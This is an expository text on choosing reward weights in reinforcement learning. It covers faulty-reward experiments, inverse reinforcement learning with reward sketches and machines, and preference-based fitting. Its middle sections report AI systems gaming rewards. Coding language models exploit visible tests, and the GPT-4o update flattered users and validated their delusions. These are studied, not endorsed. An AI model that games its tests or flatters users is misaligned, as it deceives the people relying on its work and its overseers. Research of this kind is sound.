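Some reward terms only choose among policies that are about equally good at the main task, and their weights can be set very roughly. Cavallazzi, Pérez Cuadrado and Pinelli (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning with spatial and temporal awareness for active boundary control*, trained agents to reduce heat flow through a simulated layer of fluid by adjusting the temperature along its lower wall. Two penalties encouraged the agents to vary the temperature smoothly along the wall and over time. The researchers tried each penalty at a tenth of and ten times its original weight, and the measure of heat flow stayed between 1.85 and 1.91. That range is narrower than the 1.83 to 2.11 they got from three training sessions with the same weights but different random starts. A hundredfold increase in the first penalty did make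 the temperature pattern about three times smoother.

Weights are harder to choose when one set has to work in many conditions. With food three steps from the water, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty could go up to about 0.66 before drinking forever became the better policy. At nine steps, the limit was about 0.31. Eleven of the 30 experts submitted reward functions that worked in the near layout but failed in the far one.

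A looser test of success also makes a wider range of weights appear to work. Selder and colleagues counted a button press as a success even when the agent hit the red button with the back of its hand, as some agents without an effort term did. Booth and colleagues required the best policy to match the highest possible task score in every layout, and their computational experiments also penalized slow learning. The arm study varied the weights but did not compare learning algorithms, so it cannot show whether the same wide ranges would hold with a different algorithm.

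## Undesired behaviour from misweighted rewards in simulations and a chatbot

Just over half of the experts who set rewards for Hungry-Thirsty submitted weights that made the wrong behaviour score best in one layout. In a larger task, such a mistake may do no harm if the agent is too weak to find the behaviour that the weights favour. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training agents of very different sizes on nine deliberately faulty reward functions.

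### Nine faulty rewards

The researchers used four simulations. In the first, the agent drives a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the others, it tightens or loosens social-distancing rules during a pandemic, doses insulin for a patient with diabetes, or flies a plane in the Atari game River Raid. For each simulation, they wrote a true reward to represent the designer's aims and at least one faulty version for training. They then varied the size of the policy network over two to four orders of magnitude, expecting larger networks to find higher-scoring behaviour.

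Besides being misweighted, a reward can measure the wrong thing (a wrong concept) or measure the right thing in too small an area (a wrong scope).

| Simulation | Fault in the training reward | Type | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
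| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Wrong concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Health weighted too low | Misweighting | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Wrong concept | Yes, suddenly |
| River Raid | Smooth movement weighted too low | Misweighting | No |
| River Raid | Survival with little shooting instead of game score | Wrong concept | No |
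| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Wrong concept | Yes, gradually |

Larger networks lowered the true reward in one of the four cases with misweighted rewards, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the one with a wrong scope. Misweighting looks like the mildest of the three faults, but nine cases are weak evidence. Even if the type of fault made no difference, a random four of the nine cases would include at most one of the five harmful ones about one time in six.

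The comparison also depends on how one classifies two of the cases. In the pandemic case, leaving out political cost could count as extreme misweighting, with a weight of zero. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk, and their only harm was using more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reuses this simulation with the roles swapped, treating health risk as the true reward and insulin cost as the faulty one. If the pandemic case counts as misweighting and the glucose case as harmless, the tally becomes two of five for misweighting and one of three for wrong concepts.

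A "no" in the table means only that the true reward did not fall as networks grew. Agents of every size could still have behaved worse than agents trained on the true reward. The paper's appendix suggests this may have happened. To test automatic detectors of bad behaviour, Pan and colleagues labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic, and they judged seven of ten policies from a misweighted merging task to be problematic. That task presumably used the acceleration penalty, which the main results list as harmless.

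The yes-or-no answers also don't show how much harm each fault did. *Correlated Proxies* reports that, in the merging task with average speed as the reward, agents had a median true reward of about −59,000 with only a very weak penalty for departing from an imitation of human driving, and about −1,150 with a stronger one. The gap is so large because the cars behind the stopped merging car keep waiting.

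Pan and colleagues do not give the coefficients of their rewards, even in the appendix, so readers cannot tell how large the weighting errors were. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists coefficients for two of the wrong-concept cases. The traffic reward has weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The pandemic reward has weights of 10, 0.1 and 0.01, and the true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10. That equals the largest of the other weights, though the term's influence also depends on its units.

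### The sudden shift with lane changes

When the penalty for lane changes was too small, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call such a drop a phase transition. They do not describe what the lane-changing agents did, but a small calculation shows how a gradual gain in skill can cause a sudden change in behaviour.

Suppose the agent gets 1 point for each second it saves and has 20 chances to change lanes. It should lose 5 points for each change, but the training reward deducts only 1. A clumsy driver saves little time by changing lanes, and a skilled one saves more.

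| Seconds saved per lane change | Lane changes | Effect on training return | Effect on true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 20 | +4 | −76 |
| 3 | 20 | +40 | −40 |
| 6 | 20 | +100 | +20 |

From the first row to the second, the agent's skill improves only slightly, but lane changes start to increase its training return, so it changes lanes whenever it can. Its true return falls sharply, but a designer who watched only the training return would see a small improvement.

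The harm occurs only when a lane change saves between 1 second, the penalty the designer set, and 5 seconds, the correct penalty. A smaller error in the weight narrows this range, and leaving out the penalty extends it down to zero. An agent that can save more than 5 seconds per change does better on both scores, so greater skill can also remove the harm.

This may be why some misweighted rewards look harmless. A wrong weight does harm only if the agent finds a way to trade one sub-task against another at a rate between the wrong weight and the right one, and in some tasks the agent may not find such a trade at any of the network sizes tested.

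Checking that the two rewards usually agree would not have exposed the problem. Pan and colleagues found that the training reward and the true reward were positively correlated across runs in nearly every case, including cases where optimizing one lowered the other. Arithmetic makes this less surprising. If two terms A and B vary independently by the same amount, the true reward is A + B and the training reward is A + bB, their correlation is

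(1 + b) ÷ √(2(1 + b²))

Weighting B at b = 0.1, a tenfold error, gives a correlation of 0.77, while leaving B out gives 0.71. These correlations hold only for the behaviour they were measured on. Training then moves the agent toward unusual behaviour, such as constant lane changes, where A is high and B is very low.

### Longer training on River Raid

The misweighted River Raid reward appeared harmless when Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, but it did harm in one case where they trained the same network for longer. The true reward favours staying alive while moving smoothly, and the training reward gives too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but later the true reward fell while the training reward kept rising.

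The two results are compatible because one varies network size and the other varies training time. A larger network trained for a fixed time may not get as close to the best-scoring behaviour as a smaller one trained for much longer. Early in training, an agent that learns to survive improves on both rewards. Once it survives reliably, it can raise its misweighted reward further only by giving up smoothness, which that reward penalises too lightly. If longer training counts as greater capability, two of the four misweighted rewards did harm instead of one.

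Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of increasing other kinds of capability when the reward was based on the wrong concept. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left the training reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information about infections. The training reward again stayed about the same, while the true reward fell slightly.

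### How small an error can do harm

A small error in a weight can have severe results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this using an example with three states: a final goal with a large reward M, an instrumental goal on the way to it, and a common state where the agent spends most of its time. The true reward is −1 for each step at the instrumental goal and 0 in the common state. After reaching the final goal, the agent returns to the common state for a very long time.

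Suppose M is 1000 and one full cycle takes 10,000 steps. An agent that keeps pursuing the final goal earns about 0.1 per step on average. Now suppose the training reward gives M ÷ 20, or 50, for each step at the instrumental goal. That is only 5% of the reward for the final goal, but an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns about 500 times as much per step as one that finishes the task. Under the true reward, the agent that stays loses 1 per step.

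As with the key loop in Door-Key, repeated intermediate rewards outweigh a rare final one. In this example, any reward above about 0.1 for the instrumental goal is too large.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case of an agent collecting intermediate rewards forever. OpenAI trained the agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

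The score has no term for finishing the race, so rescaling the reward for targets would have left the lagoon just as attractive compared with the race. The problem is therefore better described as a wrong measure than as misweighting, although DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Adding a finishing bonus to fix it would still have required a well-chosen weight. If a typical human run finishes the race, a bonus of more than 20% of the average human score would have raised that run's score above the agent's average in the lagoon. A smaller bonus might not have been enough.

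### Stronger language models

Recent work on capability and reward hacking has turned to language models that write code, which are usually rewarded based on automated tests, and the results are mixed.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold like the ones in Pan and colleagues' simulations. In one coding environment, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that also showed, when probed directly, that they understood how to exploit the tests. On the paper's scale, visible hacking measured 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

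*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend on long programming tasks. It compares each model's score on tests the agent can see with its score on hidden tests of the same specification. Strong and weak models both did well on the visible tests, but the weak ones did much worse on the hidden tests. The gap between the two scores shrank as general ability rose, though even the strongest models had one. A stronger model is more likely to be able to write the program properly, so it depends less on solutions that fit only the visible tests.

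Training also matters, separately from size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites a test of tool use in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and a sibling model with further reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. The review does not infer a general effect of scale from such comparisons, because test protocols differ. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward. It used a method from Apollo Research and OpenAI that teaches a model what its grader likes and checks whether the model's own preferences shift to match. Earlier work with the method had detected this shift, but it did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model.

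These experiments show that stronger agents are not always worse. They provide little evidence about misweighting, because the faulty rewards in the coding experiments are tests that miss part of the task, and no experiment varied the balance between several correct aims.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest public case of changed reward proportions in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

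OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and that the signals' "relative weighting" affects how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

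OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no weights. It also blamed the combined effect of several changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. In a hypothetical example, a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a plain one on the primary signal, and two changes each raise its relative score by 0.6. With either change alone, the plain answer still scores 0.4 higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

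If OpenAI's explanation is right, this was at least partly misweighting. User ratings are a flawed measure of a good answer, but a stronger primary signal had kept flattery down before and could presumably have done so again. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also described the problem as one of emphasis, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

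The usual checks did not stop the release. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery, and it says some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly flag flattery. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, gives a less favourable account, in which the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic and managers approved it anyway because users in the trial came back more often.

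### Goblins and gremlins

A year later, OpenAI disclosed a milder case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures frequently in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company traced the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to creature metaphors. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problems without those words.

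The problem was probably within this one signal, which was meant to reward a playful style but rewarded one sign of that style too heavily. OpenAI again published no weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much a smaller weight on the whole signal would have helped.

The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the models' own answers then went into later training data and reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress goblin mentions.

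## Inferring weights from expert demonstrations

People can usually play Door-Key well even if they can't say how much reward picking up the key should earn. Inverse reinforcement learning makes use of this by starting from recorded runs of an expert and looking for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores best. Zhou and Li use this approach to fill the holes in a sketch.

### Many weights fit the same expert

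When the reward is a weighted sum, only the totals of each measured quantity matter. Let μ_E be the list of the expert's average totals per run, and μ_π the same list for some other policy π. The weights w explain the expert if

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_π for every policy π

where the dot means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. This condition is too weak by itself. If every weight is zero, both sides are zero, and the weights "explain" any behaviour at all. An early method called apprenticeship learning rules this out by looking for the smallest weights that put the expert ahead of the learner by a fixed margin. It then trains a new learner on those weights and repeats. But Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz (2022), in *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a poor policy can have the same totals as the expert, so matching totals leaves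 the answer ambiguous.

The standard remedy is the maximum-entropy model, which treats the expert as good but imperfect. In an environment without chance, it gives each run the probability

P(run) = e^(return of the run) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of e^(return) over all possible runs. Two runs with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra point of return makes a run about 2.7 times as likely. The learner looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It raises a weight when the expert's average total for that quantity is higher than the model's, and lowers it when the expert's total is lower.

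To see what this can and can't determine, suppose only three kinds of run are possible in Door-Key, and an expert's ten demonstrations divide among them as follows.

| Run | Pickups | Drops | Goals | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Drops the key once, then finishes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Never finds the key | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let k, d and g be the rewards for a pickup, a drop and the goal, without discounting. The straight run is eight times as common as either of the others, so its return has to be higher by ln 8 ≈ 2.08. That gives two equations, k + d = −2.08 and k + g = 2.08, for three unknowns. All of these sets fit perfectly:

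| Pick up the key | Drop the key | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.08 | 2.08 |
| 1 | −3.08 | 1.08 |
| 2 | −4.08 | 0.08 |

The rows differ only by potential-based shaping, so each run has the same return in every row. The demonstrations therefore don't determine the reward for the key, which is the number the designer wanted. A run that ended with the key but without reaching the goal would help, because it would earn only k, but a good expert seldom produces one. A learner that starts with all weights at zero ends at the weights in the first row, which give no reward for the key.

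The model determines the overall size of the weights. Doubling them would change predicted odds of 8 to 1 into 64 to 1, which would no longer fit the expert's demonstrations. But this size reflects how consistent the expert was, not how much the task matters.

A designer can narrow the choice further by adding constraints. For example, if the reward for the goal must be at least as large as the reward for the key, k can be at most 1.04, which still leaves infinitely many values.

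### Filling in a reward program

Zhou and Li's 2021 method takes as input the sketch, the constraints on its holes, and the demonstrations. It adapts an idea from image generation, where one network produces fake pictures and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Here the expert's runs are the real examples.

The method trains three neural networks together. One is the agent's policy. The second, the sampler, holds a mean and a variance for each hole, which define a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over possible values. The third is a neural reward, which gives every step a number of its own and has no sketch to follow. One round of training goes like this:

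1. The agent plays a batch of runs with its current policy.
2. The program, with the sampler's means in its holes, computes the rewards for those runs.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using those rewards.
4. The sampler draws 16 sets of values, and the program recomputes the rewards with each set.
5. The neural reward learns to separate the expert's runs from the agent's.
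6. The sampler shifts toward values that make this separation fail.

After the last round, the means are the inferred amounts. The method also returns the trained policy.

Steps 5 and 6 compare two numbers for each step of a run, the neural reward f and the program's reward l. The discriminator's probability that the step came from the expert is

e^f ÷ (e^f + e^l)

If f is one point higher than l, the probability is 73%, and if they are equal it is 50%. Training therefore raises the neural reward on the expert's steps and lowers it on the agent's. The sampler searches for values that produce the wrong answer in both cases, by making l higher on the expert's steps and lower on the agent's. Broadly, an event's amount rises if the expert causes it more often than the agent does. This effect weakens as the agent improves and its runs look more like the expert's.

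The theory requires runs in the proportions that a candidate program would favour, but the available runs come from the agent's current policy. To correct for this, Zhou and Li weight each run by e^(return) divided by the probability of the agent's actions in it, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose one run has a return of 2 and an action probability of 0.02, and another has a return of 1 and a probability of 0.01. Their weights are then 0.58 and 0.42. The agent produces the first run twice as often, and dividing by the probability corrects for that.

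### Why the method samples values

Neural networks learn by following gradients, but the program's conditions prevent the holes from being adjusted directly using the gradient of the discriminator's output. One such condition caps the penalty for closing the door. Suppose the unlocking reward, ?2, is 1. At the third closing, a penalty of ?3 = −0.33 gives 3 × (−0.33) + 1 = 0.01, so the penalty applies. With ?3 = −0.34, the sum is −0.02 and the program applies no penalty. A change of 0.01 in the hole therefore makes the reward jump from −0.33 to 0, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. The gradient for ?2 is zero at this event, even though ?2 helps determine whether the agent gets a penalty.

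Sampling avoids the problem because it needs only the program's outputs. The method tries several values, scores each one, and moves the mean toward those that scored well:

change in the mean ∝ average of [score × (value − mean) ÷ variance]

Suppose the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If a value of 0.6 scores 3 and a value of 0.4 scores 1, the average is (3 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 0.01) = 10, so the mean moves up. The estimate is noisy because 16 samples only roughly indicate the best direction when there are up to a dozen holes.

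Evaluating 16 programs on every run would also be slow, because the sketches search the whole history. Zhou and Li therefore do the slow counting once, with the sketch's holes blank, and then insert the 16 sets of values.

A Gaussian can produce any number, so it can't exclude values that violate a constraint. The method instead penalizes the sampler whenever its means violate one, and multiplies that penalty by 100 million.

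A perfect fit would make e^l equal to the probability of the expert's action, which is never above 1, so l could never be positive. But the sketches need positive rewards. The sampler therefore learns an extra constant and subtracts it from every step's reward when comparing with the expert, while the agent trains on the rewards without the subtraction. Zhou and Li justify this approximation by noting that the offset is constant, but it deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Success ends the run in these tasks, so a constant at every step can change which behaviour scores best.

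### A neural reward as go-between

The 2022 method fills the holes in a symbolic reward machine instead of a program. Gradients still can't pass through the machine, but the method connects the holes to the demonstrations differently.

In the earlier method, the program's rewards enter the discriminator directly. Zhou and Li now treat the machine's rewards as hidden causes of a second, noisy set of rewards, and only the noisy rewards separate the expert from the agent. This layered arrangement of unknowns is what makes the approach a hierarchical Bayesian one. A neural reward f estimates the middle layer, and its training has two aims. It should tell the expert's steps from the agent's, using the probability

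e^f ÷ (e^f + probability that the agent takes this action)

and it should stay close to the machine's rewards. The sampler no longer tries to fool the discriminator. It only minimizes the squared difference between the machine's rewards and f, much like fitting a curve to data, and the method no longer needs to weight runs by their returns.

The paper's proof shows that, in the ideal case, training should settle where f equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. Suppose the expert takes the unlocking action 82% of the time when it is available, a typical action on an uneventful step 22% of the time, and the action that closes a door 5% of the time. The logarithms are −0.2, −1.5 and −3.0, respectively. This method also subtracts a constant from the machine's rewards before the comparison. If the constant is 1.5, the best-fitting amounts are 1.3 for unlocking,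 0 for an uneventful step and −1.5 for closing.

So an event's reward depends on how reliably the expert causes it, which is related to the event's importance but not the same. If the expert always chose the same action at each step of its route, the logarithm would be 0 throughout. The fit could then separate good events from bad ones, but the constraints would have to rank the pickup, the unlocking and the goal.

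### Results on three mazes

Both papers use the same three MiniGrid tasks, with 10 demonstrations each. The researchers infer the reward amounts in a small version of each task, then use them unchanged to train new agents in larger versions.

| Task | Holes | Amounts inferred in | Reused in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door-Key | 5 | 8 × 8 grid | 16 × 16 grid |
| KeyCorridor | 8 | Smallest version | 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 grids |
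| ObstructedMaze | 12 | 2 rooms | Up to 9 rooms |

Step 3 of each round used either PPO or AGAC, an algorithm that encourages exploration and had the previous best results on the two harder tasks. In all three small mazes, both methods reached high performance in fewer environment steps than the same algorithms needed with the default reward.

Zhou and Li report that on all three tasks, GAN-GCL and GAIL, two well-known methods that learn a neural reward or a policy from demonstrations, stayed close to zero. So did RIDE, which adds an exploration bonus to the default reward. The comparison is uneven, however, because GAIL and GAN-GCL had only the demonstrations, while the new methods also had a sketch and constraints that encode much of the solution. The default-reward agents had neither. The results show that the new methods work as a whole, but the better evidence for the inference step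 is that inferred amounts did better than random and hand-set amounts in the same sketch.

Agents in the larger mazes also learned faster with the reused amounts than with the default reward. This is plausible because the sketches refer to events rather than positions, and an event such as picking up a key is the same on any grid.

Some of the amounts depend on the size of the maze, such as KeyCorridor's cap on the rewards for opening doors. If the key earns 0.5, opening a door 0.1 and closing one −0.1, the agent is rewarded for opening the nth door only if 0.5 − 0.2n is positive, which limits the reward to two doors. In a maze with many more doors, the same numbers would leave most of the search unrewarded, so Zhou and Li expect the transfer to work if the number of doors doesn't change too much.

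In the 2021 experiments on ObstructedMaze, a PPO agent also received smaller rewards for states it had already visited in the same run. This discourages loops whatever the reward sizes are, so those results do not depend on the inferred values alone.

### How many demonstrations it takes

In Door-Key and KeyCorridor, each method needed about as much training to reach an average return of 0.8 with one demonstration as with ten. Door-Key's default formula gives an agent 0.8 if it succeeds every time in about 22% of the permitted steps.

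ObstructedMaze was harder. The 2021 method did about as well with six demonstrations as with ten, but much worse with fewer than six. The 2022 method still reached a return of 0.7 with one demonstration.

A single run can be enough because the method estimates only a handful of numbers. The sketch already specifies which features of the screen matter, whereas an unrestricted neural reward has thousands of parameters and must learn those features from the same run. Zhou and Li add that such efficiency is not unusual, since GAIL has needed very few demonstrations on some control tasks.

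### What the constraints contribute

The researchers also ran both methods without any constraints. In another variant, they kept only the constraints on the sign of each amount, such as "closing a door earns zero or less", and dropped every inequality that compares two holes.

| Method and task | No constraints | Signs only |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, Door-Key | About as good as the default reward | Not reported |
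| 2021, KeyCorridor | Not reported | Faster than the default reward, but less stable than with all constraints |
| 2022, Door-Key | High performance after more training | Not reported |
| 2022, KeyCorridor | Failed | Similar performance with less training |
| 2022, ObstructedMaze | Failed | Similar performance |

In the last two rows, demonstrations alone did not determine usable reward amounts for 8 or 12 holes, which fits the ambiguity in the three-run example. Knowing only which events are good and which are bad was enough to make inference work again.

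It is less certain that the additional inequalities help. On KeyCorridor they made training steadier in 2021 but slower in 2022, and Zhou and Li suggest that in 2022 the inequalities ruled out some good values. This could happen because an inequality that protects the designer on every grid can also exclude values that work on a particular one. In the Door-Key grid with the goal 20 steps away, for example, a drop penalty of 0.09 was enough for a pickup reward of 0.1, but the relation ?4 + ?5 ≤ 0 forbids it.

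An inequality can also be wrong. The 2022 paper repeats the probable sign error in the Door-Key relation, ?3 + ?2 ≤ 0. If the code used the printed sign, the agents learned the task with practically no penalty for closing the door.

### What the sketch contributes

A person had to write each sketch, and the one for ObstructedMaze took considerable ingenuity. With so many balls and boxes in the way, it is hard to judge an action when it happens. Once the agent unlocks a door, the sketch therefore cancels the rewards for all steps since the previous unlocking and gives new ones only for the actions that led to this door: opening the box that held the right key, picking up that key for the last time, and moving the ball out of the way.

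Zhou and Li compared this design with two simpler machines that leave out the hindsight step. The hindsight machine did best in the two-room maze, where the method inferred the reward amounts. Both simpler machines beat it in the nine-room maze, so a designer who relied only on the two-room results would have picked the machine that transferred worst. Zhou and Li suspect that cancelling so many rewards made them too sparse in a large maze. They used one of the simpler machines for their main transfer result, so that result benefited from a choice among three designs.

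This is the same kind of overfitting that Booth and colleagues found in hand-tuned rewards, but here it affects the structure. Inference from demonstrations does not protect against it, because the demonstrations also come from the small maze.

Both papers name the human effort of designing sketches or machines as the main thing to reduce in future work. All their experiments also took place in the easier setting of grid worlds, where the simulator can report exactly when the agent picks up a key or opens a door. A robot would have to detect such events with cameras and other sensors, and a mistaken detection would produce a mistaken reward.

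### Inferring the structure as well

Later researchers have tried to remove the sketch-writing step by inferring the stages of a reward machine from data. Only some of their methods also infer the reward amounts.

Saqur and colleagues first search for a small set of stages that makes the events in the expert's runs as predictable as possible. They then apply the maximum-entropy model with a separate set of weights for each stage, so that reaching the office can earn a larger reward when the agent has the coffee. Their method succeeded on four multi-step office tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail, where apprenticeship learning and ordinary maximum-entropy inference failed. With a simulated robot arm and 16 expert runs, it learned three of four tasks. The fourth needed seven stages, and the researchers suspect that the search settled on a wrong structure.

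Inferred structures can also include accidental details of the expert's behavior. For the coffee-and-mail task, the method found six stages when four would have been enough. One of the extra moves appeared because the expert happened to cross location D, which was irrelevant to the task, on the way to the coffee.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine from differences in the expert's behaviour. If an expert patrolling four rooms in order acts differently on two visits to the same tile, it must be at a different stage of the patrol each time. Each such pair of histories becomes a logical constraint, and a solver looks for the smallest reward machine that satisfies all the constraints. A separate inverse reinforcement learning step then finds the sizes of the rewards.

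If the task has S positions and the machine has at most u stages, histories of S × u² steps are guaranteed to contain all the available evidence. For a 4 × 4 grid and four stages, that is 256 steps, although 6 were enough in the experiment. The guarantee covers the machine only up to policy equivalence, so the inferred machine leads to the same behaviour as the original but may have different reward amounts. The machine's structure can also remain uncertain. In a block-stacking task, the robot acts at random both after it succeeds and after it irrecoverably fails, so an observer can't tell the two stages apart. More than 1000 machines with up to four stages fitted the data.

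A method that recovers reward amounts only up to policy equivalence is not enough for a designer who wants intermediate rewards, because it cannot identify which amounts speed up learning. Sowerby and colleagues found that learning speed varies widely among rewards with the same best policy.

The most recent papers focus on structure. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that events are labelled and infers from positions alone which tiles are pickup points, drop-off points or danger zones. On the room patrol, comparing all histories of up to nine steps produced 414 million constraints and took up about 25 gigabytes. Selecting the most informative histories reduced this to 292,000 constraints and still recovered the right machine in nearly all trials. The paper leaves the reward amounts to earlier methods. It also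 assumes that the expert's policy is known exactly, which a handful of demonstrations cannot provide, and its experiments use 4 × 4 grids.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, by Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), deals with unreliable event detection. Even an accurate sensor can mislead when the event is rare. If 2 of 108 tiles have coffee and the sensor is right 99% of the time, a detection means only a 65% chance of coffee. The method learns the task's stages from the agent's own runs, without an expert. It uses fixed reward amounts rather than inferring them: 1 for a completed task, −1 for an irrecoverable failure and 0 otherwise. Reward shaping guides the agent along the way, based on how far it has probably progressed through the reward machine.

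## Inferring weights from comparisons and from the designer's own draft

Demonstrations don't determine how large the reward for picking up the key should be, partly because a good expert seldom finds the key and then fails to reach the goal. Untrained agents do this more often, and a person can easily say whether such a run is better than one in which the agent never finds the key. Comparisons between runs therefore provide information that demonstrations lack. The designer's first set of weights also provides information, even if it contains mistakes.

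### Fitting weights to comparisons

To learn from comparisons, a program shows a person pairs of recorded runs, asks which run in each pair is better, and looks for weights that give the preferred runs higher returns. People sometimes contradict themselves, so most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two returns into a probability of preferring run 1:

P(1 over 2) = e^(G₁) ÷ (e^(G₁) + e^(G₂)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(G₁ − G₂)))

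Training adjusts the weights to make the person's answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose a passenger compares car trips, and the reward is t for each minute saved and −s for each hard stop. In ten pairs, the faster trip saves one minute and has one extra hard stop, and the passenger prefers it twice. In ten other pairs, it saves three minutes and has one extra hard stop, and the passenger prefers it eight times. The model fits these answers exactly when

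t − s = ln(2 ÷ 8) = −1.39

3t − s = ln(8 ÷ 2) = 1.39

so t = 1.39 and s = 2.77. One hard stop cancels two minutes.

A perfectly consistent passenger would give the program less information. If they always reject the faster trip when it saves one minute and always choose it when it saves three, any s between t and 3t fits every answer. Doubling both weights makes the answers more probable, so the fit can keep increasing the weights indefinitely. To narrow the range, the program would need a comparison in which the faster trip saves two minutes.

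*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this fitting as logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute value. When people compare clips of equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes both returns equally, so their answers can't reveal it. In a task that ends, such a constant can make the agent stall or quit early. A weighted sum with no constant term avoids this problem, but a neural network reward can contain one without anyone noticing.

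*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model: preferences are transitive, they depend on a single number, only the difference between the two rewards matters, and answers about different pairs are independent. People often violate these assumptions. For example, a passenger may care about an extra minute on a short trip but ignore it on a long one, although the difference in reward is the same.

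### A score for agreement

Comparisons can also test a reward function that someone has written by hand, without training an agent. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this purpose. It applies a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b, to the person's preferences and the reward function's returns:

TAC = (P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

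P is the number of pairs that the reward function and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Their example is a car whose reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on 10% of trips and completes the rest safely has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer the parked car. The three outcomes and the risky policy form six pairs, and the reward function's ranking disagrees with the person's on one of them, so the score is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. A crash penalty above 90 would raise the score to 1.

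Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change the score. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either in tasks that never end, as long as the compared runs start from the same mix of states. The choice of runs matters, because similar runs can hide a disagreement about other behaviour. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 varied runs closely tracked scores from 1,200.

In the Hungry-Thirsty study where practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions, their success rate rose from 65% to 93% when they could see each function's TAC. However, the test favoured TAC because the researchers used the same task measure to rank the runs used to compute it and to decide which reward function was better.

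### The Lunar Lander study

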